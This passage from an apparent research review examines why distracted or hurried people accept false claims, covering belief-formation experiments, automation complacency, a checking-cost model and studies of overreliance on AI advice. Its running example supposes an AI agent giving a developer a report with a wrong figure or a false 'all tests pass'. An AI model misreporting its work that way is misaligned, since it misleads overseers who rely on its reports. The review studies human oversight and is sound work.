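The distracted person makes 6 more mistakes per hundred true claims and 14 more per hundred false ones. Distraction damaged her memory for both labels equally, so the larger increase for false claims doesn't show that it mainly interfered with rejecting falsehoods. If she guessed "true" whenever she forgot a label, her score on true claims wouldn't fall.

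The percentages from the invented-word experiment fit this explanation fairly well. Suppose that after a tone, participants remembered 22% of labels, whether true or false, and otherwise guessed "true" 44% of the time, "false" 19% of the time and neither the rest of the time. They would then have called 56% of true definitions true and 15% false, compared with the actual 58% and 17%. They would have called 34% of false definitions true and 37% false, compared with the actual 33% and 35%.

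A version of the model in which memory can differ between the two labels matches those four figures exactly if people remembered 32% of "true" labels and 13% of "false" ones, which is the Spinozan pattern. With only about 66 answers of each kind, we can't tell which version is right. The guessing version also works only if people lean towards "true" after a tone, which is a weakness because they made both mistakes equally often without one.

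Better evidence comes from experiments designed for this kind of analysis, including several that Nadarevic and Erdfelder published in 2013 and 2019. Nadarevic and Bell report that in most of the experiments that used the model to control for guessing, people remembered "true" and "false" labels equally well. In one of the 2019 experiments, undistracted people remembered "true" labels better than "false" ones.

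The 2019 paper also tested load, and *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) summarises the results. A second task reduced people's memory for both "true" and "false" labels on trivia statements, but only for "true" labels on nonsense statements. This last result is the opposite of what the Spinozan account predicts, even though the nonsense statements most resemble Gilbert's invented definitions.

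Nadarevic and Erdfelder's explanation is that people store a label when it is useful. Someone learning a language needs the correct translations and can forget the wrong ones, whereas someone preparing for a multiple-choice test benefits from knowing which answers are wrong. If so, which label people remember less well when they are busy would depend on what they expect to need, and there may be no general answer.

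The 2024 experiment used another method to test whether expectations matter. Nadarevic and Bell showed 208 people 60 advertising claims for made-up brands, such as a claim that a jam had no additives. A green badge marked a claim as true, a red badge marked it as false, and 12 claims had no badge. One group saw 36 true claims and 12 false ones, and the other group saw the reverse. If people make a mental note of whatever surprises them, the first group should have remembered "false" better and the second group "true".

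Neither group remembered one label significantly better than the other. In the group that saw mostly true claims, the estimated probability of remembering the label was .62 for "true" and .66 for "false". In the group that saw mostly false claims, it was .61 for "true" and .57 for "false". These small differences are in the direction we would expect if surprising labels were easier to remember, but they could easily be chance (p = .32). The experiment was designed to have a 95% chance of detecting a difference of .15, so it could have missed a real difference of a few hundredths.

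These results are evidence against Gilbert's picture of the mind as a library where only the novels have tags. In such a library, a book that had been checked and found to be nonfiction would look the same as one that nobody had checked. People in this experiment could often tell a confirmed claim from an unchecked one.

These results don't settle whether understanding includes believing. A person can remember a green badge the way she remembers a picture next to the text, and she may have believed the claim before she noticed the badge. Nadarevic and Bell also did not vary load, so their experiment can't show how distraction affects either label, and only the 2019 experiments are relevant to that question.

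### A fact-check read under load

In all of these studies except those using crime reports, researchers asked people to recall a label or judge a statement. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, also looked at how people reasoned a week later. They wanted to know whether a correction can backfire by introducing people to a false claim they had never heard. They expected this to be most likely under load, because distracted readers might remember the claim but forget the correction.

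Participants in the third experiment read 12 short fact-checks in the style of social-media posts. Each repeated an unfamiliar claim and marked it "TRUE" with a green tick or "FALSE" with a red cross. One of the true claims was that the unicorn is Scotland's national animal. Before each fact-check, participants saw a pattern of dots that they had to recognise afterwards. One group saw four dots in a line, which is very easy to remember, and the other saw seven scattered dots.

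A week later, participants answered questions whose answers would depend on whether they believed the claims, and then rated their belief in each claim directly. A comparison group answered the same questions without seeing any fact-checks. The analysis covered 408 people. Higher scores mean more agreement with the claim.

| | No fact-check | Fact-check, light load | Fact-check, heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
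| False claims, reasoning | 5.11 | 4.74 | 5.08 |
| False claims, belief rating | 4.52 | 4.02 | 4.16 |
| True claims, reasoning | 4.79 | 5.41 | 5.35 |
| True claims, belief rating | 4.03 | 5.49 | 5.11 |

The reasoning scores look much as Gilbert would have predicted. Under light load, learning that a claim was false made people reason less as if it were true. Under heavy load, learning this had no detectable effect. The difference between the two load groups was significant (p = .010). Confirming a true claim worked about equally well under both loads.

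The belief ratings don't show this pattern. Heavy load did not significantly change how much people believed the false claims (p = .50). People who saw a correction under heavy load believed the claims less, if anything, than people who had seen no fact-check (p = .066). The load groups differed most on true claims, but that difference could also have been due to chance.

Ecker and colleagues suggest that people need to recollect a correction to avoid reasoning from the false claim, and that load weakened that memory. This would also help explain why the two measures gave different results. A question that repeats the claim may remind people of the red cross, while a question that only touches on the subject may not. Someone could therefore correctly call a claim false when asked about it, but still rely on it when thinking about something else.

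The comparison group, which never saw the false claim, makes it possible to test a strong Spinozan account. On that account, people who read the claim under heavy load should have believed it and then often failed to reject it, so they should have ended up more inclined to believe it than the comparison group. The two groups' reasoning scores were practically the same (5.08 and 5.11). Load removed the benefit of the correction, but it didn't make people worse off than if they had read nothing.

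The result makes it less likely that reading false claims while distracted leaves people with many lasting false beliefs, at least if each claim comes with a clear correction. It doesn't refute the idea of a brief initial belief, because there was a delay, and a belief formed in a few seconds might well fade within a week. The red cross may also have worked for some readers, which would have lowered the average.

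### What both sides can accept about load

If the developer is busy when her colleague warns her about the wrong figure in the agent's report, both accounts allow that she is less likely to remember the warning than if she had been listening properly. On both accounts, if someone later asks her for the figure and she has to answer, she may well email the wrong one. A Spinozan would say that she had believed the figure since she first read it and never managed to reject it, while a Cartesian would say that she had lost track of whether it was right and used it because most figures in reports are.

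The two accounts lead to different predictions when the distracted user is free not to answer. If she is unsure of the figure, she could leave it out or look it up, and distraction would take up some of her time instead of causing a mistake. If she believes it, she has no reason to do either. Street and Kingstone's results favour the first account, although their students were recalling labels in a laboratory, where they could answer "unsure" without penalty.

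The two sides partly agree about people who aren't distracted. Pantazi and colleagues found that undistracted students who had been told which statements were false still used the false ones in their judgments. Porot and Mandelbaum, who are on the other side, think people seldom make the effort to reject a claim even when they could, and do so mainly when they expect to hear something that conflicts with their views. On either view, spare attention helps only if a person has some reason to use it on the claim.

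## What else could make busy people accept more?

Distraction could make people accept more false claims even if the Spinozan account is wrong. Rejecting a claim usually takes some work, such as thinking of an objection or looking at the evidence, and a busy person may not do it. Researchers have proposed several explanations of this kind, which lead to different predictions about true claims.

### No attention left for arguing back

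In *On Resistance to Persuasive Communications*, Festinger and Maccoby (1964) played college students a speech attacking fraternities. Some students watched a film of the speaker, while others heard the speech over an unrelated, amusing silent film. The amusing film made fraternity members easier to persuade but made little difference to other students.

Festinger and Maccoby proposed that people who disagree with a speaker silently argue back, and that the film took up the attention the members needed to do this. The other students, who had less to argue about, saw the same film, so it probably didn't work just by putting people in an agreeable mood.

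People who put up with a distraction to follow a speech might also justify the effort by deciding that the speech was good. If so, distraction should make any message more persuasive. Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) tested this in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*. Students listened to arguments for raising tuition fees while noting where an X appeared on a screen, and the researchers made the task harder by flashing the Xs more often. Distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong arguments less persuasive.

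Distraction seems to block whatever thoughts a person would otherwise have, including favourable ones. The Spinozan account gives no reason to expect distraction to reduce agreement with a good argument.

This mechanism also requires people to have objections that distraction can block. *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change* (1976) reports that distraction failed to increase persuasion when the topic was a cultural truism, a belief so widely shared that people have rarely had to defend it. We would expect this if people had few counterarguments ready, but an experiment can fail to find an effect for many reasons. The paper called for a more rigorous test with a different kind of topic.

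These experiments measured attitudes towards proposals, and a strong argument can support a false claim. If an assistant gives persuasive reasons for a wrong answer, this mechanism should make a distracted reader less likely to accept it. A bare "all tests pass" contains no argument, but the developer can still object if she knows, for example, that the tests normally take ten minutes and the agent finished in two. Distraction might keep her from making that connection.

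### Judging headlines on a first impression

People may also accept a false claim because it seems right at first and they don't think about it further. *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) tested this in the experiment mentioned earlier. People judged headlines within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots, and could then revise their answers. A separate group answered only once, with no time limit. The main experiment had 1,012 participants and used 16 actual headlines from social media, half of them false.

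People believed fewer of the false headlines in their second answers, given after extra thought, than in their first. They preferred headlines that suited their politics, but no more strongly the second time, although some psychologists had expected extra thought to make people more partisan because they would use it to defend such headlines.

The effect was moderate. For example, if belief in true headlines stayed the same, people who believed 25% of false headlines after thinking about them would believe about 32% when rushed. An earlier study of 623 people, which used politically neutral headlines, found a somewhat larger effect.

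Bago and colleagues compared the hurried answers with those of the group that answered only once. Belief in true headlines that suited people's politics was about the same in both, but hurried people believed fewer of the true headlines that didn't.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the Spinozan account, which says a shortage of attention should not make people reject true statements. But it isn't strong evidence, because the researchers hadn't planned this comparison and found no such political difference when they compared people's first and second answers.

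Sultan and colleagues, who used only a deadline, found that accuracy fell for true headlines too. The other study did not find this, but in both studies people under pressure were worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

A hurried judgment can also influence people after they have time to reconsider. With the neutral headlines, people's second answers were better than their first, but still worse than those of people who had never had to rush. In the main experiment, this happened only with headlines that went against people's politics. A developer who decides during a meeting that a report looks fine may therefore not fully correct that impression when she rereads it later.

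### Not looking at the gauges

In the main experiments, everyone at least looked at the claim. But people who supervise machines often miss a failure because they are looking at something else. Researchers call this insufficient checking "automation complacency."

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults use a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks while software monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 faults pushed a needle away from its normal position, and the software corrected most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the needle and press a key.

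For some participants, the software was equally reliable throughout, catching 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of them and 9 for the other half. For the remaining participants, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. After the fourth block, this second group detected more than 80% of the faults the software missed. The group with constant reliability did significantly worse in every block after the first, and its detection rate stayed low. When the researchers turned the software off for the last 20 minutes, this group improved but didn't catch up.

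On average, the software missed the same number of faults for both groups, so the difference was not due to one group having more practice at finding them. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the difference, reasoning that people form a view of a device when they first use it and that this view hardens if the device always behaves the same way. People whose software kept changing had a reason to keep watching it.

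The evidence about busyness comes from two experiments, with 40 people in total, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). When people had to handle the joystick and the fuel as well as watch the gauges, those whose software had constant reliability became much worse at detecting failures after about 20 minutes. When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the software's reliability varied.

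Another experiment in the 1992 report supports the idea that the tasks competed for attention. People watched the gauges themselves and responded faster to a fault when software took over one of their other tasks. Their accuracy also seemed to improve, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The benefit shrank with practice.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. On this account, people shift their attention to the tasks that will visibly go wrong without it, even if their beliefs about the automated task haven't changed.

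Busy people who accept more may not be making a mistake. The researchers in the 1992 experiment told participants that software would watch the gauges, so they should focus on the other two tasks, though they also said that the software was imperfect and needed supervision. Some of what looks like complacency may have been people following instructions. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected more generally that even someone who divides her attention perfectly will miss some failures, so to call her complacent, researchers have to show that she looked less often than she should have.

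The green light falsely indicated that the gauges were normal, and participants who missed a fault acted as if that were true. In the broad sense used here, they accepted the claim. But many of them may never have considered whether the gauges were normal, so their failure to press a key is weak evidence of what they believed.

### Checking only when it pays

A busy person may also skip a check because she has something better to do. In Lijo's example, checking pays only if a source makes errors more than about 0.85% of the time. The same model shows how long to check when the error rate is higher:

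b = k / (c − r)

best checking time = k × ln(q / b)

Here q is the source's error rate, and b is the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile. k is the average time it takes to find an error, c is the time lost if she misses one, and r is the time it takes to fix one she finds. All three are in minutes and, as before, k is 5, c is 600 and r is 10. The longer she checks, the less likely it is that an error remains, so each further minute is worth less. She should stop when the chance that the report contains an error she hasn't found falls to b.

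Lijo doesn't include competing work, but we can add it in two ways. If the developer has something urgent to do, each minute of checking may matter as much to her as three ordinary minutes, which triples b. If she keeps getting interrupted, she may take twice as long to find errors, which doubles k and therefore b. The table shows what she should do if the agent's reports are wrong 4% of the time.

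| | Error rate at which checking pays | Best checking time | Share of false reports she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else to do | 0.85% | 7.8 minutes | 21% |
| Each minute costs three | 2.5% | 2.3 minutes | 64% |
| Errors take twice as long to find | 1.7% | 8.6 minutes | 42% |
| Both | 5.1% | None | 100% |

She accepts almost five times as many false reports in the last row as in the first, although she has no bias and judges the agent's reliability correctly. In the third row she checks for slightly longer than she would without interruptions but still misses twice as many errors, so time spent checking is a poor measure of how well someone checks.

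A low error rate has a similar effect because it reduces the benefit of checking. Suppose the developer has nothing else to do. If 20% of reports are wrong, she should check each one for about 16 minutes, and she will accept only 4% of the false ones. If 1% are wrong, she should check each one for less than a minute, and she will accept 85% of the false ones. In both cases, she accepts about 8 or 9 false reports out of every thousand reports she receives. A more accurate agent saves her time, but she lets through just as many errors until the agent is so reliable that she should stop checking. This exact balance depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, and it doesn't hold under others.

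In the model, checking a true report never leads her to reject it, so she accepts every true report however busy she is. Being busier raises only her acceptance of false reports, because she accepts whatever she hasn't checked. The Spinozan account predicts the same pattern, so researchers who found it in an office could not conclude that the workers automatically believed what they read.

Some evidence suggests that people do weigh effort against benefit in this way. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Earlier studies had found that people accept just as many wrong answers when an AI explains its answers as when it doesn't. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in those studies had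 taken about as much effort as doing the task.

In one study of 340 people, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in an easy maze, but reduced it in a harder one. In a hard maze, checking an explanation takes much less effort than finding the exit alone. In two further studies, the reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. In another study, of 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned a larger bonus.

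These studies varied the difficulty of the work and the pay, but not how busy people were. They support the idea that people check less when checking takes more effort, but they don't show that a second task adds to that effort. People's responses also don't always fit the model neatly. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people were pushed to think harder, for example by having to wait for an explanation. They accepted fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer correct ones.

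The 1992 gauge experiment counts somewhat against this account. People whose software missed 7 faults out of 16 had much more reason to watch the gauges than people whose software missed 2. But Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference in how well the two groups detected the faults their software missed. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference.

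A worker may also check enough for her own interests but too little for everyone else's. If a missed error wastes 600 minutes in total but only 60 of the developer's own, checking saves her time only if the agent is wrong more than 10% of the time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* makes a similar argument about workers and institutions. In its model, being slightly worse at checking can make rational workers switch abruptly to delegating more and checking less than is best for the institution.

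Skipping checks can also affect how reliable a person thinks the AI is. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who can do a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. The simulation assumes that users learn how good the AI is only by verifying, and that they otherwise receive a noisier signal that makes it look better than it is. This is not a finding about people, but it suggests how a busy week could have lasting effects. Someone who stops checking because she has no time may come to think that the AI rarely makes errors, and then see no reason to start checking again.

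### How to tell the explanations apart

Each of these mechanisms can make people accept more false claims, and more than one may operate at once. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at how people respond to true claims as well, and compare people who have one task with people who have several.

Researchers also have to measure how well people do the other task. If a larger bonus for catching errors makes busy people catch more of them, they may have been rationing their checks. But the bonus may also have made them less busy by leading them to neglect the other task. Complacency and rationing are especially hard to separate, because giving a reliable system less attention may be a sensible way to ration attention.

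| | True claims when people are busy | False claims when people are busy | One task or several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinozan account | Little change | Accepted more | A second task or a deadline is enough |
| Blocked counterarguing | Accepted less if the arguments are strong | Accepted more if the arguments are weak, less if they are strong | A second task matters if it takes up the attention needed to think about the arguments |
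| Less deliberation | Little change, or accepted less if they seem wrong at first | Accepted more if they seem right at first | A deadline can be enough with only one task |
| Automation complacency | Little change, since a working system needs no response | Missed more often, especially if the system's reliability seems constant | Mainly with several tasks |
| Rationed checking | Little change if people accept what they don't check | Accepted more, especially if errors are rare or cheap | Several tasks make it worse, but people with one task also skip checks that cost too much |

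## Do people under time pressure accept more wrong answers from AI?

People under time pressure accepted more wrong answers from AI in some experiments but not in others. The effect is hard to see partly because people accept many wrong answers even without time pressure. Someone who already follows four out of five wrong answers can't follow many more under a deadline.

### Wrong answers with no deadline

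In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People seldom write about such details, so a language model trained on text tends to make them up, and the model in these experiments got nearly all of them wrong. Only some participants could consult the model, but all of them could decline to answer.

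The five experiments had 3,132 participants in total. In one, people without the AI said "I don't know" or left the answer blank 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, people rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was about 30 without the AI and 76 with it.

Three of the experiments also tested whether money made people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the results of an experiment with 843 people that repeated this rule at every question. The last column is the remainder.

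| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, money | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With no money at stake, access to the AI more than doubled the share of wrong answers. It also cut the share of right answers from 28% to 11%, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right without it.

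When money was at stake, people consulted the AI less often (for an average of 4.5 of the six questions, instead of 5.3), declined more often and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would do less to make people decline if they had the AI. Money raised the share of declined questions by 9 points without the AI and 6 points with it, but the gap between those increases could easily be chance. The AI had a much bigger effect than the money. Under the payment rule, people with the AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, while people without it lost about half a cent.

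In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared beside every question whether or not people wanted it. The results were similar. With money at stake, people declined 7% of the time if they saw the AI's answer and 39% if they didn't.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that in advance. The payment rule made it worth answering whenever an answer seemed more likely to be right than wrong, and someone used to good answers from AI could reasonably have thought the AI's answers met that standard. Three better-known models that the researchers tested often got these questions right, except for the hardest question. The experiments therefore show that people rarely decline to answer once an AI has suggested an answer, even when they can say they are unsure, as they could in some of the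 older experiments on true and false labels. They are weaker evidence that people didn't think about the advice. Still, people were more accurate when money was at stake, so at least some of them could have been more careful without it.

### Problems that suggest a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could open a chat with an AI (OpenAI's GPT-4o) during each problem. Hidden instructions made the AI give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

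The first study had 359 participants and no time limit. Participants with access to the AI chat opened it for just over half of the problems. When they asked it for help, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The second of those figures overstates the AI's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Participants without the chat got only 45.8% of the problems right, and many of their mistakes were probably the same as the AI's. Comparing accuracy is more informative. People who could use the chat got 71.0% of problems right when the AI had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, including problems for which they never opened the chat. If the AI affected their answers only when they opened the chat, a wrong answer lowered their chance of solving the problem by about 27 percentage points, and a right answer raised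 it by about 46.

People with the chat were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

### A limit of 30 seconds

In their second study, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds for each problem and 257 people as long as they liked. Everyone could use the chat on six of the seven problems. Shaw and Nave expected the countdown to make people rely on the AI more.

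| | No limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed a wrong answer after asking | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Followed a right answer after asking | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Solved the problem that came without the chat | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Solved the problems that came with the chat | 51.9% | 38.9% |

In Shaw and Nave's study, people under a time limit opened the AI chat slightly less often and followed a slightly smaller share of the wrong answers it gave them. Multiplying these two rates gives the share of available wrong answers that people adopted, which was about 40% without the limit and 36% with it. The largest change was that they followed fewer of the right answers. Shaw and Nave write that time pressure shifted people towards either intuition or the AI, but these figures show no shift towards the AI.

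Accuracy fell by about as much on the problem that people had to solve without the AI, so the drop is weak evidence that they deferred to it more. The researchers also counted running out of time as a wrong answer, so part of the drop comes from people who gave no answer.

Time pressure could still affect how often people accept wrong answers. If half of the AI's answers were wrong, people asked for and received roughly 415 wrong answers without the time limit and 340 with it. With that many answers, the true change in the share they followed could be anywhere from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 4. The real range is wider because each person answered several problems, and one person's answers are not independent of each other.

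Timeouts add to the uncertainty. Someone who opened the chat and read the answer but ran out of time before typing it might be counted as not having followed it. Suppose this happened on 10% of the problems for which people opened the chat. Among the problems they finished, they would then have followed 80% of the wrong answers, compared with 74.6% without a time limit, and 75% of the right ones, still down from 80.3%.

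The paper tests a narrower question, whether the time limit changed how people treated right answers compared with wrong ones. Without the limit, people were slightly more likely to follow a right answer than a wrong one, and with it they were slightly less likely to. (Treating the average follow rates as hit and false-alarm rates, d' goes from about 0.2 to −0.1.) The model estimates that the limit reduced the odds of following a right answer relative to a wrong one by 39%. This was not significant (p = .102), and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 66% to a rise of 10%. Because that interval includes both a large fall and no change, the result isn't evidence that time pressure had no effect on people's ability to pick out the right answers.

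### Paying people and telling them when they are wrong

Shaw and Nave's third study had 450 participants and no time limit. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each problem they solved, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When this group asked the AI for help, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%).

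The group with payment and feedback was mostly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Calculated from the average rates, this ability (d') was about 0.3 in the ordinary group and 1.2 in the group with payment and feedback, while bias toward accepting answers was fairly similar (c = −1.0 and −0.8). The study doesn't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible. Feedback may have mattered a lot, since it let people discover that the AI was often wrong.

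Getting better at telling correct AI advice from wrong advice is different from becoming sceptical of all of it. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading AI advice cut accuracy from 51% to 34% in an art task for non-experts, and from 51% to 44% in a dermatology task for professionals. In the art task, the people who best resisted the misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. Some were probably just reluctant to follow the AI at all.

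Wrong answers from the chat still lowered the scores of people who received payment and feedback. They solved 64.2% of problems when they had no chat and 45.5% when the chat gave the wrong answer, a gap of 19 points. The gap in the ordinary group was 12 points, though the difference between the gaps could be due to chance. People who tried harder rejected more wrong answers, but when they did follow one, it was more likely to replace a correct answer, because they would have solved more of the problems themselves.

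### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, the experts saw the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The researchers measured reliance by how far an expert had moved from her first estimate (I) to her final one (F), compared with how far she still was from the AI's estimate (A):

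reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

An expert who first estimated 30%, then saw the AI's estimate of 50% and settled on 40% would score 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase (p = .017).

However, the countdown did not make experts abandon correct judgments for wrong advice more often. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one type of genetic test. Experts abandoned a correct judgment after seeing a wrong AI estimate in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. In these cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. That difference is based on only 19 cases in each condition, and the researchers did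 not test whether it was significant.

The 19 cases are about 7% of all the estimates, including those for which the AI was right and those that the expert had already got wrong. That figure can't be compared with the 80% in Shaw and Nave's first study, which is the share of wrong answers that people followed.

Greater reliance also didn't make the experts less accurate overall. Without the AI, they were off by an average of 13.6 points when they had time and 15.3 when they were hurried. With the AI, the averages were 11.7 and 12.2. Hurried experts with the AI were slightly more accurate than unhurried experts without it, so moving towards its estimate was often a good idea.

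Reliance also may not have risen, because the measure ignores direction, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. If the expert in the example had settled on 20%, moving away from the AI, she would still have scored 0.25. A countdown that only made people's estimates more erratic could therefore raise the score. In a separate analysis that accounts for direction, the AI's estimate also carried more weight under the countdown (0.48 against 0.41). But erratic first estimates could have contributed to that too, because they would predict the final ones less well.

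### Older experiments with deadlines

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2020) provides the clearest evidence that people in a hurry accept more wrong answers from AI. The researchers showed 47 people facts about 36 school students, along with an AI's prediction of whether each student would pass or fail a class. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to make their own prediction for each student. In eight cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction of moderate difficulty.

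People followed 52% of the reversed predictions, which were wrong, when they had 10 seconds, and 33% when they had 25 seconds. They followed about 90% of the other predictions, most of which were right, under both time limits. The Spinozan account predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if people skipped checks to save effort.

The evidence is fairly weak. Each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, and the confidence interval for the trend nearly included zero. The researchers also told participants that the AI was 85% accurate to make them rely on it, although only 58% of its predictions in the main part of the experiment were right. The experiment therefore shows how time pressure can affect people who have reason to trust the AI too much.

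In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through a list of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A timer showed a suggested time of one minute per alien, but people could take longer.

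In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five minutes with the timer and five minutes without it. When the recommendation came with the puzzle, they followed 51% of the wrong or second-best recommendations without the timer and 56% with it, but the difference was not significant (p = .13). People kept hurrying after the timer was removed, which may have hidden part of the effect. In the second experiment, 316 people worked either with or without the timer throughout, and those with it followed significantly more of the wrong or second-best recommendations (p = .008).

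Half of the recommendations counted as mistakes were medicines that would have worked. A hurried person who accepts a medicine after checking that it would work has accepted something true, even if a better choice was available. The result shows that people under time pressure accept more of what the AI recommends, but it is less direct evidence that they believe more falsehoods.

### What people stick to when they hurry

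These results may differ because of what people saw or thought first. Psychologists have long found that people start from the first answer they have and adjust it, but stop adjusting too early when they are short of time. Time pressure should therefore keep people close to the AI's answer if they see it first, but make them follow less of its advice if they have already formed a view.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, use this idea to explain why two earlier experiments seem to disagree. In Rastogi and co-workers' experiment, people saw the AI's prediction with the question, and those with more time moved further away from it. In Cao and co-workers' experiment, people first did tasks such as estimating a count on their own, and then saw the AI's recommendation. With more time, they were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Swaroop and colleagues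 describe Cao's results as more mixed, with reliance rising or falling depending on the task and the stage at which time pressure began.

The table shows the share of wrong AI answers that people followed in three of these studies. The figures for the alien puzzles include second-best answers and cover only the first experiment.

| | When the AI's answer appeared | More time | Less time |
|---|---|---|---|
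| *Deciding Fast and Slow* | With the question | 33% | 52% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | With the question | 51% | 56% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, own answer first | After a first answer | 37% | 42% |
| Shaw and Nave | When the person asked for it | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The pathology study also fits. The experts had given their own estimates at least two weeks earlier and had probably forgotten most of them, so the AI's estimate was in effect the first one they had. They seemed to rely on it more under time pressure.

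The explanation may also account for why Shaw and Nave's participants followed fewer right answers under time pressure. They read each problem before they opened the chat, so many of them would already have had the tempting answer in mind. If the AI then said "10 cents", they had no reason to think again. If it said "5 cents", they had to work out why their own answer was wrong, which is hard to do in 30 seconds. On this reading, hurried people stuck to their first impression, and this looked like trust in the AI whenever the AI gave the same wrong answer. The timeouts could also explain some of the drop, since a person who is still puzzling over "5 cents" is more likely to run out of time.

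This result is hard for the Spinozan account, on which hurry should leave right answers alone.

One row of the table doesn't fit the explanation, which predicts that a timer makes people follow less advice when they have to answer first. When Swaroop and colleagues made people answer first, they followed a slightly larger share of poor recommendations with the timer than without it. The increase is small enough to be chance. People followed fewer poor recommendations overall when they had to answer first, so the order seems to matter even if it doesn't reverse the effect of time pressure.

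Nobody has tested the explanation on all these tasks together. The studies also differ in how hard the questions were, how often the AI was wrong and whether a time limit kept people from answering, and any of these could also matter.

### Ignoring advice that is too much work

Pressure can also make people follow an AI less. Reading a recommendation and comparing it with one's own view takes effort, which people can avoid by keeping their own answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time, while the other sometimes saw only "No advice available".

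Both groups received advice in the last two decisions, but earlier, one group had always received it and the other group's AI had sometimes given none. Self-rated financial experts accepted the advice 38.2% of the time if they had always received it and 53.3% of the time if they had not. Among everyone else, the figures were 73.4% and 68.1%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the mental effort of self-rated experts who receive constant advice and have to keep weighing it against their own opinions.

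Another explanation is that confident people may have decided the AI wasn't worth listening to. When it would otherwise have stayed silent, the AI sometimes told the group that always got advice to choose a different option that was only as good as their first choice. The advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether burdened people also reject wrong advice. But it does show that more AI advice doesn't always lead to more acceptance, at least among people who trust their own judgment.

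Someone who ignores a recommendation about a pension can keep her own choice. The developer who reads an agent's report in a meeting may not have this option, because she may have no opinion of her own about whether the tests pass.

### More thought and more mistakes

In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), people who took longer did not accept fewer wrong answers from an AI. We might have expected them to accept fewer if hurry makes people accept wrong answers. Johnson asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. For some, the disease was mild and the bonus for good work was £1.50. For the others, the disease was deadly and the bonus was £4.50, but they had to be more accurate to earn all of it.

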